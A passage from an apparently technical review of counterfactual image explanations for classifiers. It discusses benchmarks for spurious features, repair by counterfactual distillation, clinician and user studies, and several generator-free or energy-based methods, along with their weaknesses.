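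| Copyright tag | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 86.6 | 8.3 |
| Copyright tag | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 81.7 | 69.6 |
| Squares | ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 0.0 |
| Squares | DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Squares | FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 7.4 | −3.3 |
| Squares | SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 93.4 |
| Tissue | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| Tissue | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 2.1 | −3.8 |
| Tissue | FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 16.3 |
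| Tissue | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 22.0 |

On the tissue images, DiME ranks first and SCE last by flip rate, but SCE ranks first on the other three scores. DiME flipped 93% of the decisions while almost never changing the feature that the classifier relied on most. The results were similar when Bender and colleagues replaced the classifier for the tagged portraits with a vision transformer, a different type of network. DiME flipped 90.0% of the new classifier's decisions with a gain of −0.4, while SCE flipped 66.5% with a gain of 30.9. Comparing these methods by flip rate alone would therefore favor DiME, even though it revealed less.

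The dominant rate also has weaknesses. DiME scored 74.7 on the tagged portraits, although only an eighth of its flips carried over to the surrogate and its counterfactuals hardly helped with repair. One possible reason is that the score also counts changes to the tag that are too faint to make a difference to another network or a viewer.

A more basic problem is that an editing program could score well while ignoring the classifier. Suppose a program always reverses the brightness of the background. On the dataset of squares, nearly all its edits would flip the contaminated classifier, and nearly all would carry over to the surrogate. If the classifier follows the background in 90% of the cases where the two features conflict, the program's dominant rate would be $100/0.9\approx111$. In 2026 the researchers replaced this ratio with a score that penalizes too much and too little equally, which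 would give the program 90 out of 100. Its edits would also be very useful for repair, and it would rank near the top of the table.

A generator can behave like this program if nearly all the smiling faces in its training data carry a tag. The method would then score as having found the planted feature, because the classifier in the test happens to use it.

### Repair as a test of explanations

The gain comes from counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which uses counterfactuals as extra training data for a classifier that may rely on a spurious feature.

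1. The program generates counterfactuals that flip the classifier.
2. A teacher, either a person or a network without the bias, decides whether the true class of each image has changed.
3. If it has not, the image joins the training set with its original label. A portrait in which only the tag changed stays "not smiling".
4. The classifier trains further on the enlarged set, which weakens the link between the tag and the label.

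Researchers call the images kept in step 3 "false counterfactuals". Although these images misrepresent the class, they may still explain the classifier faithfully.

Bender and colleagues consider the gain the most trustworthy of their scores because its last step measures accuracy on real, balanced images. A classifier learns nothing useful from an invisible pattern that fools several networks. They found evidence of such patterns in their own earlier method, SCE. On portraits where blond hair went with gender, they made two attempts per portrait with each method and counted the stronger one. SCE flipped the predictions of both the classifier and the surrogate for 96.5% of the portraits, compared with 58.9% for DiDAE, the method the paper promotes. But SCE often did so by painting masks and textures that no longer looked like faces, and its gain was 23.4, compared with 35.5 for DiDAE.

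The gain was unstable between the two papers, however. On the squares, DiME produced a flip that carried over for about 9% of all images in 2025 (31.9% of 28.4%) and 8.0% in 2026, but its gain rose from 9.3 to 69.1. FastDiME's gain rose from −3.3 to 66.3. ACE's gain in 2026 averaged 38.8, with a standard deviation of 38.8 over four runs. The researchers note that a few reasonable images may be enough to repair a classifier on a simple dataset, which would explain how DiME got a high gain with so few good flips. If so, a high gain shows that some of the counterfactuals were useful, but not that each one would show a viewer what the classifier relies on.

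Other scores on tissue images also shifted between 2025 and 2026. ACE's score for changing the dominant feature rose from 12.8 to 93.9, but the formula and the network that measured the features had both changed. The share of SCE's flips that carried over to the surrogate fell from 100.0% to 78.9%. The same research group produced all these figures, so differences between laboratories cannot explain the shifts. Small gaps between methods in such tables deserve little weight, especially because the slower methods were run only once on the portraits and tissue images.

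*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested repair under harder conditions. It compared CFKD, using SCE as the explainer, to two other methods that use explanations and two that do not. The five datasets included the squares, portraits with a watermark, tissue images, and photographs of ovarian follicles, in which maturity naturally correlates with size. In the artificial versions, each classifier had 800 training images, with only 8 from each of the rarest combinations of label and spurious feature. The validation set had two from each.

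Explanation-based methods generally did better than the others, and CFKD was the most consistent. Most of the other methods needed labels for the spurious feature, which are rarely available, and an automated labeling tool struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. Choosing among versions of a model was also unreliable because there were so few rare examples. Bender helped develop both SCE and CFKD, so this is not an independent confirmation.

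The study supports SCE's usefulness for repair, but it doesn't compare SCE with other counterfactual methods. Its watermark test is also fairly easy for a generator, because every portrait had a watermark and only its opacity varied with the label. An edit could darken or fade the existing mark and never had to add one.

### A black dot on chest X-rays

A test that uses only a contaminated classifier can show whether a method reveals a feature that the classifier uses, but not whether the method would also display that feature for a classifier that ignores it. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Kumar, Fathi and colleagues, 2023) adds the comparison with a classifier that ignores the feature.

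They placed a black dot with a radius of 9 pixels at the centre of chest X-rays. They say the dot was on 90% of the pneumonia images, but their counts (5,413 with the dot and 1,526 without) give 78%. About 10% of the healthy images also had it. They trained one classifier normally and another with Group DRO, a method that focuses on the groups with the largest errors, such as sick patients without a dot. The second classifier did better on the rare combinations of dot and diagnosis, which is evidence that it relied less on the dot. This test didn't require a generator. They repeated the experiment on another set of X-rays, where medical devices such as pacemakers were correlated with pleural effusion.

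For each classifier, they trained a CycleGAN to convert images between sick and healthy, using the classifier to check the result. A separate network $d$ learned to detect the dot or the device. The spurious correlation latching score is the average of $|d(x)-d(x_{cf})|$, the absolute change in $d$'s output between the original and the edit.

| Score | Dot, ordinary classifier | Dot, Group DRO | Devices, ordinary classifier | Devices, Group DRO |
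|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity to the original | 98.03 | 98.44 | 98.21 | 98.36 |
| Average pixel change | 7.68 | 7.86 | 4.93 | 5.68 |
| Change in the classifier's output | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Change in the dot or device detector | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.22 |

The usual scores are almost the same for the two classifiers, and only the detector distinguishes them. The edits for the ordinary classifier removed the dot or, on some healthy patients, enlarged it. The edits for the other classifier mostly left the dot alone and changed the lungs.

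This is encouraging, because training pushed the generator to remove the dot in both cases. The dot was on 78% of the sick images and 10% of the healthy ones, so a CycleGAN that only matched the healthy images would have had to remove it from at least 68% of the sick ones. The much lower score with Group DRO suggests that the classifier's influence and the penalty on unnecessary changes largely overcame this pressure. The remaining 0.12 could come from the generator or from the classifier still relying on the dot to some extent. The device results are less certain because the detector was only moderately accurate (AUROC 0.82, against 1.0 for the dot).

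However, each classifier had supervised the training of its own generator, so the comparison shows only that the classifier and generator together responded to the difference. It does not show what would happen if an auditor used a single existing generator to explain both classifiers, as most diffusion methods do.

### Tests aimed at the generator

A generator trained on contaminated images has seen the planted feature many times and can usually draw it, so a test that uses one cannot reveal a coverage gap. According to the 2026 paper, every method in its benchmark needs a generative model trained on the relevant dataset. The 2025 paper names the software for its diffusion model but not the training images.

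In one of the 2026 experiments, the classifier and the generator had partly different training data. Bender and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats, using photographs filtered so that water jets were associated with fireboats. They generated the edits with a model pretrained on all of ImageNet and searched 6,144 directions, each intended to represent one visual concept. For each direction, they counted the edits that changed the actual classifier's prediction and measurably changed the intended concept. The water jet ranked first, with 92 such edits.

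Finding the right direction among thousands is a harder test than changing one of two features, and a program that ignored the classifier would be unlikely to pass it. But ImageNet contains fireboats with water jets, so the generator could draw the feature. The check also confirms only that the intended concept changed, and other things may have changed too. In a similar experiment with railway cars, edits along a direction for rail tracks often rearranged the whole scene, and some removed the car.

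A direct test for coverage gaps would withhold the planted feature from the generator. For the copyright tag, the classifier would learn from tagged portraits and the generator from untagged ones. Adding and removing the tag need separate scores. When an explanation requires adding a tag, the generator cannot draw one, so the best result is a reported failure. The worst is a convincing edit of something else, like the wide grin in the earlier example, and the experimenters would count how often this happens. When an explanation requires removing a tag, the generator may paint it out only because it is unfamiliar, and would do the same for a classifier that ignores tags. The experimenters could also increase the share of tagged portraits in the generator's training data step by step, as Cohen and colleagues did with tumours, to find out how common a feature has to be before it appears in explanations.

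Testing for entanglement requires two classifiers and one fixed generator. One classifier learns from portraits in which the tag goes with smiling. The other learns from portraits in which tags appear at random, so that they are no help in recognising a smile. The test measures how often the edits change the tag for each classifier. Invented results show why both classifiers are necessary:

| Share of edits that change the tag | Generator's tags go with smiles | Generator's tags appear at random |
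|---|---|---|
| Classifier that uses the tag | 95% | 90% |
| Classifier that uses only the mouth | 70% | 5% |

A benchmark that tested only the contaminated classifier would report a 95% success rate for the first generator, but the second row shows that most of these changes would have appeared anyway. The difference between the rows measures how much the explanation depends on the classifier. It is 25 points for the first generator and 85 for the second.

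TIME's design should make it do badly on this test, because the method tries nearly the same edits for any two classifiers that label the training images similarly.

None of the experiments described above combines these conditions. Väth and colleagues explained seven classifiers through one generator, but they knew what a classifier relied on only in the case of the random network, which had learned nothing. Kumar and colleagues knew that their classifiers differed but trained a separate generator for each. In the 2025 benchmark, both classifiers for the tagged portraits were trained on the same contaminated data.

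The dataset of squares would be the easiest place to start. Its images are only 64 by 64 pixels and, apart from some added noise, four numbers determine each one, so a program can draw any combination of square and background exactly. Experimenters could then compare every explanation with an image in which only the background, or only the square, had changed.

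## Tests with users and medical experts

Researchers who show people counterfactual images ask them whether an image looks real, what has changed in it, or which features the classifier uses. Only the last question tests faithfulness, because a generator with no connection to the classifier could still produce realistic images with changes that viewers recognise. To judge the answers to that question, researchers need to know which features the classifier uses from some source other than the edited images.

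### Whether the image looks real

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, edited photographs of the retina to move a classifier's answer between "healthy" and "diabetic retinopathy" (retinal damage caused by diabetes). They used DVCE, the diffusion method that combines the gradient of the classifier under audit with that of a robust classifier. Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw sets of three photographs, two real and one edited, for up to 20 seconds each and tried to pick out the edited one. They were right 36.3% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. With an older method that uses no diffusion model, ophthalmologists were right 90.4% of the time and AI researchers 80.6%. Three of the paper's authors were among the participants.

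The edits were less convincing on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina's layers in cross-section. Ophthalmologists did better than chance on every type of edit and spotted 66.7% of the scans that the method edited to look normal. In scans of advanced disease, the diffusion model tended to fill the cavities with normal-looking tissue without restoring the layers to their normal thickness.

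The classifier had nevertheless labelled all these scans normal with high confidence. Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to rely on texture and ignore thickness, since most diseased scans in its training data showed advanced disease. If so, the uncorrected thickness that let ophthalmologists recognise the images as generated was also a clue to how the classifier works. A more realistic generator that corrected the thickness too would have hidden that clue.

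### Whether people recognise the change

In *Explaining in Style*, Lang and colleagues tested whether viewers could recognise the changes StylEx makes when it moves one style coordinate of its generator. Each viewer saw four animations of a photograph changing. The two on the left changed the same coordinate, and the viewer had to say which of the two on the right also changed it. Guessing would be right half the time. Lang and colleagues compared the six leading coordinates from StylEx with six that an older search had found in a standard StyleGAN2.

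| Classifier | Correct matches, StylEx | Correct matches, older search |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96.0% | 78.3% |
| Perceived age | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Cats or dogs | 93.3% | 65.0% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91.6% | 91.0% |

Viewers recognised the two methods' changes to leaves about equally well, even though the older search's coordinates flipped far fewer of the leaf classifier's decisions.

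Other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. Everyone used "glasses" for the leading coordinate of the perceived-age classifier. All but one of StylEx's coordinates had a word that appeared in every description, while fewer than half of the coordinates from the older search did. This is good evidence that each coordinate has a consistent visible effect. Viewers answered no questions about the classifier in either task.

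### Whether people can find the classifier's features

For *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) built a dataset for which they could measure what the classifier uses. Their program, Two4Two, draws two kinds of abstract animal out of eight blocks. One pair of legs is shifted towards the middle of the body in a "Peeky" and outwards in a "Stretchy". For a narrow range of leg positions, both kinds are equally likely. Colour helps to decide these cases, because Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. The shape of the blocks also correlates with the class, but only where the leg positions already determine it. Background colour and posture are unrelated to the class.

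The program can redraw an animal with a single property changed, so Sixt and colleagues could measure each property's effect on the classifier. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of decisions, colour 7.1%, shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. Background changes flipped decisions almost as often as shape changes did, but in no consistent direction. Sixt and colleagues therefore counted legs, colour and shape as relevant, and background and posture as irrelevant.

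In the preregistered main study, 240 people recruited online each saw 50 images in one of three forms. The simplest was a grid of unedited images sorted into five columns by the classifier's score. The second was a set of counterfactuals in which each row showed one animal redrawn to get different scores. The third highlighted "concepts", recurring patterns that a program had found in the network's internal responses. Participants then marked each of the five properties as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. The researchers discarded the answers of 48 people who had copied text or misunderstood the task.

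| Property | Correct answer | Counterfactuals (62 people) | Sorted images (71) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Relevant | 100.0% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Shape | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

Overall, counterfactuals did not do significantly better than the sorted images. They helped people recognise that the legs and the colour mattered, but also made people more likely to think that the background did. Sixt and colleagues had not preregistered these comparisons of single properties, but they corrected them for the number of tests.

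The sorted images cannot contain generator bias because they need no generator. If a counterfactual method helps people no more than sorted images do, an auditor has little reason to accept the risk of that bias. Many studies compare counterfactuals only with other explanation methods. That comparison would have made these counterfactuals look excellent, because scores with the concepts were far below the 50% expected from guessing.

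However, the test favored the sorted images, because all three relevant properties correlate with the class in the data and neither irrelevant one does. A participant who only noticed which properties tend to appear with each animal would have answered all five questions correctly without learning anything specific to this classifier. A harder test would include a property that correlates with the class but that the classifier does not use, such as the photographer's stamp in the earlier examples. Sorted photographs would make the stamp look relevant, and so might counterfactuals from a generator that links it to smiles. Participants also chose from a list of five properties, which an auditor of a real classifier would not have.

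The study's most useful finding for counterfactual methods is that very slight side effects, here in the background, can mislead viewers who are looking for clues. Sixt and colleagues used a separately trained network to measure each property in the counterfactuals. On a scale of roughly 0 to 1, the legs changed by an average of 0.662, shape by 0.624, colour by 0.440 and background by only 0.045. Of the 21 participants who said they had noticed the background changing, 12 concluded that it was relevant and 9 that the change was too small to matter.

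The classifier was an invertible network that generated its own counterfactuals, as in ECINN, so these side effects did not come from a separate generator. A separate generator with its own learned correlations could easily change the background by more than 0.045.

The size of a visible change also appears to be a poor guide to its importance to the classifier. Shape changed more than colour in the counterfactuals, but changing only the colour moved the classifier's score more (median 0.886, against 0.577 for shape).

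### Pneumonia and the problem of the right answer

*GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) studied a classifier that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. The researchers trained a CycleGAN to convert X-rays between "normal" and "pneumonia" and penalised it when the classifier did not assign the converted image to the intended class. The edits flipped 94.7% of the classifier's decisions, compared with 37.8% for a CycleGAN trained without the classifier.

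Only eight of the 118 participants had experience in health care. Each participant saw either counterfactuals or heatmaps from LIME or LRP, two established methods that highlight the regions that contributed most to a decision. Participants predicted the classifier's answers for 12 X-rays, half of which it had misclassified, and then described what they thought it relied on. Those who saw counterfactuals predicted its answers about 1.5 standard deviations better than those who saw heatmaps. Their descriptions also scored 0.66 standard deviations higher than those of the LIME group and 0.85 higher than those of the LRP group.

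Part of the advantage in prediction probably comes from the format. Participants moved a slider between the original X-ray and its counterfactual, and the counterfactual nearly always belonged to the class the classifier had not predicted. Anyone who saw white patches fade from the lungs could infer that the classifier had predicted "pneumonia", without knowing why it had done so.

The scores for the descriptions depend on what the researchers accepted as correct. Mertes and colleagues gave points for mentioning opacity, the whitish areas that pneumonia causes in the lungs, because the X-rays in the "pneumonia" class all carried the label "lung opacity". This is a reasonable guess about what the classifier relies on, but they did not check it by another method. A generator trained on these two classes would learn to add and remove opacity even if the classifier relied on something else, and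 viewers who mentioned opacity would still get full marks.

Some participants who saw heatmaps wrote that the classifier relied on the spine, heart, abdomen or armpits, and the researchers scored these answers as wrong. The participants may have been right, because LIME and LRP compute heatmaps from the classifier without generating new anatomy, though heatmaps can mislead too. Participants who saw counterfactuals trusted the classifier more than those who saw LRP heatmaps. If the classifier relied on regions outside the lungs, the counterfactuals would have increased trust in it for the wrong reason.

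### Whether doctors agree with the edit

Ilanchezian and colleagues also tested whether their edits of retinal photographs were clinically meaningful. Five ophthalmologists judged whether each of 20 real and 20 edited photographs showed retinopathy serious enough for a referral. For an edited photograph, the correct answer was the edit's target class. The ophthalmologists were right for 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the edited ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

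The test was small, and the reported confidence interval for edited photographs runs from about 64% to 88%. The researchers also used only edited photographs that more than five participants in the realism test had taken for real.

A larger test of the same kind would still not measure faithfulness. Suppose a classifier had learned to recognise retinopathy by a camera logo that appears mostly on photographs from a clinic for diabetic patients. A faithful edit would add the logo and leave the healthy retina unchanged. The ophthalmologists would grade the retina healthy, so the edit would fail the test. An unfaithful edit that added both lesions and the logo would pass.

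Experts' agreement that an edit makes clinical sense can come from the generator having learned the disease, whatever the classifier uses. Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose ophthalmologists approve 90% of the edits when a classifier relies on lesions. If the generator readily adds lesions for any classifier, they might also approve 70% of the edits for the classifier that relies on the logo. An auditor who started with even odds between the two classifiers and then learned that an ophthalmologist had approved an edit should put the probability of the first at only

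$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.7}\approx 56\%.$$

If the generator seldom added lesions unless the classifier responded to them, ophthalmologists might approve only 10% of the edits for the logo classifier. The same approval would then raise to 90% the probability that the classifier responds to lesions. The ophthalmologists' judgement is equally good with either generator.

The retinal study suggests that this concern is realistic. Ilanchezian and colleagues trained the diffusion model on the classifier's photographs plus 2,631 others, most of them showing disease, and showed it diseased retinas more often to balance the classes. When only the ordinary classifier guided the model, it added hardly noticeable lesions to healthy retinas. It added clear lesions only with help from the robust classifier. However, it removed lesions from diseased retinas even when only the ordinary classifier guided it. The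 ordinary classifier's gradient may have been more informative for removing lesions, but adding noise and redrawing the image may also remove small lesions without any guidance. Running the method with no classifier would show how many lesions disappear anyway.

Doctors also cannot comment on features that the generator never draws. In a version with five grades of disease, the method usually added only a few scattered haemorrhages when the target was either of the two most severe grades, and the classifier gave the target grade a probability below 25%. Bleeding into the interior of the eye and clouding of the image, which occur in advanced disease, never appeared. Ilanchezian and colleagues think the training data contained too few examples, but add that the classifiers may not have used these features, and the edited images are consistent with both explanations.

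### Panels that interpret the changes

Google researchers gave experts a more open task in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*. They applied StylEx to classifiers for eight tasks, using photographs of the outer eye, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Some tasks, such as detecting cataracts, were familiar to doctors, while others, such as identifying smokers from their retinas, were not. For each leading attribute, a clinical specialist described the visible change, and then a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists discussed why it might be useful to the classifier.

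The panel recognised several known signs of disease, including types of cataract and an enlarged heart. It also identified attributes that had little to do with the body. Underexposure in chest X-rays was associated with a prediction of "abnormal", and eye make-up with a prediction of low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia. Including social scientists was a good idea, since a panel of doctors alone might have looked for a biological explanation of every attribute. The researchers present the panel's interpretations as hypotheses for further study and say they did not design the method to establish causes.

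They propose checking these hypotheses against the medical literature or with new studies. The literature can confirm that a feature goes with a condition in patients, but not that this classifier uses the feature, and a generator trained on images of those patients would probably have learned the same link. The coordinate that adds make-up changes the classifier's prediction, but it might also alter the colour of the eyelids, and the classifier might be responding to that. Photographing the same people with and without make-up would test this without a generator, as Jeanneret and colleagues did with frowning. The exposure hypothesis is even easier to test, because a program can darken or brighten a real X-ray.

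DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, asked dermatologists to interpret counterfactuals for five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from conditions that resemble it. They concluded that the classifiers relied both on features that dermatologists use, such as pigment patterns in the lesion, and on undesirable features, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the photograph's colour balance.

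The pigment finding is most exposed to the problem described above, because any generator trained on these images has to learn what melanomas look like. The undesirable features are better evidence that the method can reveal shortcuts, since dermatologists had no medical reason to expect them. But a generator can learn those too, if the melanoma photographs came from different clinics or cameras than the others. An auditor could check the colour balance by shifting the colours of real photographs and running the classifiers again, but skin texture is harder to change without a generator.

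Even the features a classifier does use may explain only part of its performance. The DREAM framework estimates how much of a classifier's performance the identified signals explain, and its abstract gives about 42% for dermatology and 15% for radiology. A panel could therefore approve every identified feature while most of the classifier's performance remained unexplained.

*MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lets experts make the changes themselves, without a trained image generator. The user chooses a part of the heart outlined in an MRI scan, and the tool replaces it with the same part from real patients whom the classifier labelled differently. Doctors expect high blood pressure to thicken the muscular wall of the left ventricle, so they can check whether swapping in a thinner wall lowers the predicted risk. A change in the prediction must come from the replaced part or from the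 way it joins the rest of the image.

Two medical experts evaluated the tool and found it helpful for comparing the influence of different parts of the heart and for checking the classifier against medical facts. They also questioned whether the recombined hearts were clinically plausible, because the structure and function of each part depend on the others. A classifier might respond to mismatched parts in a way it never would to a real patient's heart. The tool also tests only the parts that someone has outlined, so it would not reveal whether a classifier relied on a scanner artefact elsewhere in the image.

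## Separating the classifier's contribution from the generator's

Like MiMICRI, several other methods do without a separate image generator, but they take their edits from the classifier itself. This removes one source of bias, but the edits can be unrealistic or invisible, which is the problem generators were meant to solve. An auditor can also keep the generator and run controls to measure how much of an explanation depends on it.

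### Realism from the classifier alone

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, used three methods to turn the same handwritten 9 into a 7. The classifier, a small neural network, was highly confident that all three results were 7s. One was almost indistinguishable from the original 9, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third, generated by a separate autoencoder, looked much more like a 7. They point out that the third may still be a poor explanation, because its realism comes from the autoencoder. They think a counterfactual should be only as realistic as what the classifier has learned allows.

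Their method, ECCCo, therefore needs an estimate of what the classifier has learned about the appearance of each class. It takes this from energy-based modelling, which converts a classifier's raw score $f_y(x)$ for class $y$ into a probability distribution over images:

$$p_\theta(x\mid y)\propto e^{f_y(x)}.$$

The energy of an image $x$ for class $y$ is its negative score, $-f_y(x)$, and images with low energy count as typical of the class. Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual faithful if it follows the distribution that this energy defines for the target class. They sample from that distribution by starting from random inputs and repeatedly raising the target score while adding a little noise. "Unfaithfulness" is the counterfactual's average distance to these samples, and "implausibility" is its average distance to real examples of the target class.

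The search for a counterfactual $x'$ minimises four terms:

$$L_{clf}(x')+\lambda_1\,d(x,x')-\lambda_2\,f_{y}(x')+\lambda_3\,\Omega(x').$$

The first term moves the classifier's prediction to the target class $y$, the second keeps the edit small, and the third lowers the energy. The last term, $\Omega$, penalises ambiguous results and comes from conformal prediction. Researchers hold back some labelled examples, record how badly the classifier's output fits each correct label, and choose a cut-off that, for example, 95% of these examples meet. For a new input, they list every label that meets the cut-off. A clear 7 might get only the label 7, while a digit between a 7 and a 9 might get both. $\Omega$ is a smoothed count of the labels on the list, so the search favours inputs with only one label.

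Altmeyer and colleagues tested ECCCo on eight datasets. Most were tables of numbers, such as credit records. The two image datasets were MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small greyscale pictures of digits and clothes. In the table below, lower values are better. A joint energy model is a classifier that also learns to generate examples of its classes during training.

| Data and classifier | Measure | Plain search | Search in an autoencoder's codes | ECCCo |
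|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, ordinary networks | Unfaithfulness | 4.04 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| House prices, ordinary networks | Implausibility | 1.13 | 0.58 | 1.94 |
| House prices, joint energy models | Unfaithfulness | 1.71 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| House prices, joint energy models | Implausibility | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Digits, simple network | Unfaithfulness | 0.247 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Digits, simple network | Implausibility | 0.344 | 0.301 | 0.420 |
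| Digits, convolutional network | Unfaithfulness | 0.249 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| Digits, convolutional network | Implausibility | 0.335 | 0.301 | 0.387 |

On house prices, ECCCo's counterfactuals were unrealistic for the ordinary networks and fairly realistic for the joint energy models, as the method intends. The image results are much weaker. The three methods differ by up to 0.12 in implausibility but by at most 0.005 in unfaithfulness, possibly because samples from an ordinary image classifier look like noise and all the counterfactuals are about equally unlike noise.

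The measure also favours ECCCo, because the search lowers the same energy that defines the samples. And the energy can change without any change in the classifier's decisions. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score leaves all the class probabilities as they were, since

$$\frac{e^{f_y(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}},$$

but it multiplies the distribution that ECCCo uses by $e^{g(x)}$. Two classifiers that agree on every image could therefore get different explanations. Ordinary training puts no constraint on $g$, whereas joint energy training does, which is another reason to trust the method more for joint energy models.

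### Reflection across the decision boundary

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, search among the classifier's own internal features. Let $z$ be the features in the last layer before the class scores, and let $w$ and $b$ be the differences between the target class's weights and bias and those of the present class. The classifier prefers the target class when $w^{\top}z+b$ is positive. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats the boundary between the two classes as a mirror and moves the features straight through it:

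$$z_k=z-2k\,\frac{w^{\top}z+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The published formula leaves out one division by $\lVert w\rVert$, so its halfway point lies on the boundary only if $w$ has length one. With the division restored, the difference between the two scores is $(1-2k)(w^{\top}z+b)$. If it starts at −3, it reaches 0 at $k=0.5$ and 3 at $k=1$, where the features are the mirror image of the originals. No other model influences the path up to this point.

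Chowdhury and colleagues then train a network $G$ to turn the features into an image, using a discriminator as in a GAN and additional losses that compare the classifier's features and outputs on the generated image with the intended ones. $G$ is therefore trained for one classifier, much like StylEx's generator. At larger image sizes, the generated images were blurry or artificial because the classifier's last layer does not keep fine detail. They solved this by passing detail from the classifier's earlier layers to $G$, with a mask that limits changes to the areas most important to either class.

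A generator of this kind has less room for bias than one whose own latent space is searched, because the classifier alone determines the intended features. But if the classifier ignores lipstick, its last layer may contain little information about lipstick, and whether lipstick appears then depends on $G$. Inside a mask around the mouth, $G$ will probably draw whatever usually accompanied the intended features in the training photographs.

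Chowdhury and colleagues tested Mirror-CFE on digits, clothes, blood cells and faces. With the usual penalty on distance from the original image, the generator $G$ learned to flip the decision by adding noise too faint to see. They replaced this penalty with one that keeps distances between images in proportion to distances between features. Even so, they describe the first image past the boundary as adversarial for blood cells and for two of the three pairs of clothes. The changes became visible nearer to $k=1$, but those images are well past the boundary and may include more changes than the classifier needed to flip its decision.

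They also blurred the finished images, which should destroy a faint adversarial pattern. The classifier still gave the target label to 99% of the first images past the boundary, for both clothes and blood cells. The blur test therefore passed images that the researchers had judged adversarial. $G$ trained against this classifier and may have found patterns that survive blurring, so passing the test does not prove that an edit is meaningful.

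### Pixel values from other images

Kelly and colleagues don't use an image-generating network. Their method looks for the regions the classifier needs in images it labels diseased, and uses the pixel values in those regions to edit an image the classifier labels healthy.

1. For each image in a reference set of diseased images, a program called ReX covers different parts with a fixed value, usually black, and records the classifier's answers. It looks for a minimal set of pixels that is enough by itself for the label "diseased" and whose removal changes the label.
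2. For the healthy image, the method finds the closest diseased image, measured pixel by pixel.
3. It lists the pixel values in that image's region, sorted and without duplicates.
4. It places a rectangle on the healthy image, centred where the region was, and moves each pixel inside it towards the nearest value on the list, querying the classifier after every step.
5. If the decision has not flipped when the image reaches a distance limit, it tries a larger rectangle. After a flip, it smooths the rectangle's outline.

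The method is deterministic, and the user can choose where to put the rectangle. In one published example, a classifier missed a visible tumour in a brain scan, and changing a small patch of pixels was enough to switch its prediction to "tumour".

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on every image that two existing classifiers labelled negative, 560 brain MRI slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions. They report only the share of images that flipped within a given distance of the original, not the overall flip rate. This share was 85% for the brain scans within a perceptual distance (LPIPS) of 0.25, and 67% for the skin photographs within 0.48. GANterfactual and MoPaDi, a diffusion method, both did worse than the method at short distances but better on the skin photographs at longer ones. GANterfactual flipped most of the brain scans, but it changed them so much that none stayed within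 the largest pixel distance allowed, the 99th percentile of distances between images in the dataset.

The GAN's edited images were also much more alike than the originals. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the GAN had learned a shortcut, turning every input into nearly the same picture. Explanations that hardly vary with the input are of little use for understanding individual decisions. An auditor can check for this lack of variation without knowing which features the classifier uses.

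Their own method has different weaknesses. The list in step 3 records pixel values but not their positions, so the edit transfers a tumour's brightness and loses its shape and texture. If the prediction flips, a patch of that brightness was enough to change it, or perhaps the classifier responded to a bright rectangle with hard edges, which does not occur in patients. Smoothing is meant to reduce this problem, but the published algorithm smooths after its last query and returns the image without testing it again. The regions in step 1 also depend on how the classifier responds to images that are mostly black, which were probably absent from its training data. The edits can contain only values from the reference images, so a narrow reference set limits what the method can find, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge.

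These drawbacks matter less to someone who only wants to know how easily a decision flips, but a doctor may learn little from a brightened patch. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

### Counterfactuals that go beyond the classifier

Two methods described earlier reduce how much the classifier's mistakes affect the image. This makes them unsuitable for auditing the classifier, but their images can serve as comparisons.

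After the classifier's decision flips, LeapFactual can continue towards the true class boundary by repeatedly adding slightly more information about the target class than it removes (about 2.5% more in one experiment). Cao and colleagues call the resulting images "reliable".

In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on a fifth of a collection of galaxy images and made edited copies of its training images. They labelled each copy with its target class and retrained the classifier with the copies included.

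| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A fifth of the collection | 81.1% |
| The same, plus counterfactuals that stop at the flip | 79.7% |
| The same, plus "reliable" counterfactuals | 82.4% |
| The whole collection | 85.3% |

The drop to 79.7% suggests that many of the ordinary counterfactuals did not show the class that the classifier assigned to them. The "reliable" images are better training data, but the method has no access to the true boundary. It learns from the classifier's predicted labels, so the extra steps lead towards images typical of what the classifier puts in the class. An auditor could still compare the two versions of each edit, because anything that appears only in the later version was not necessary for the flip.

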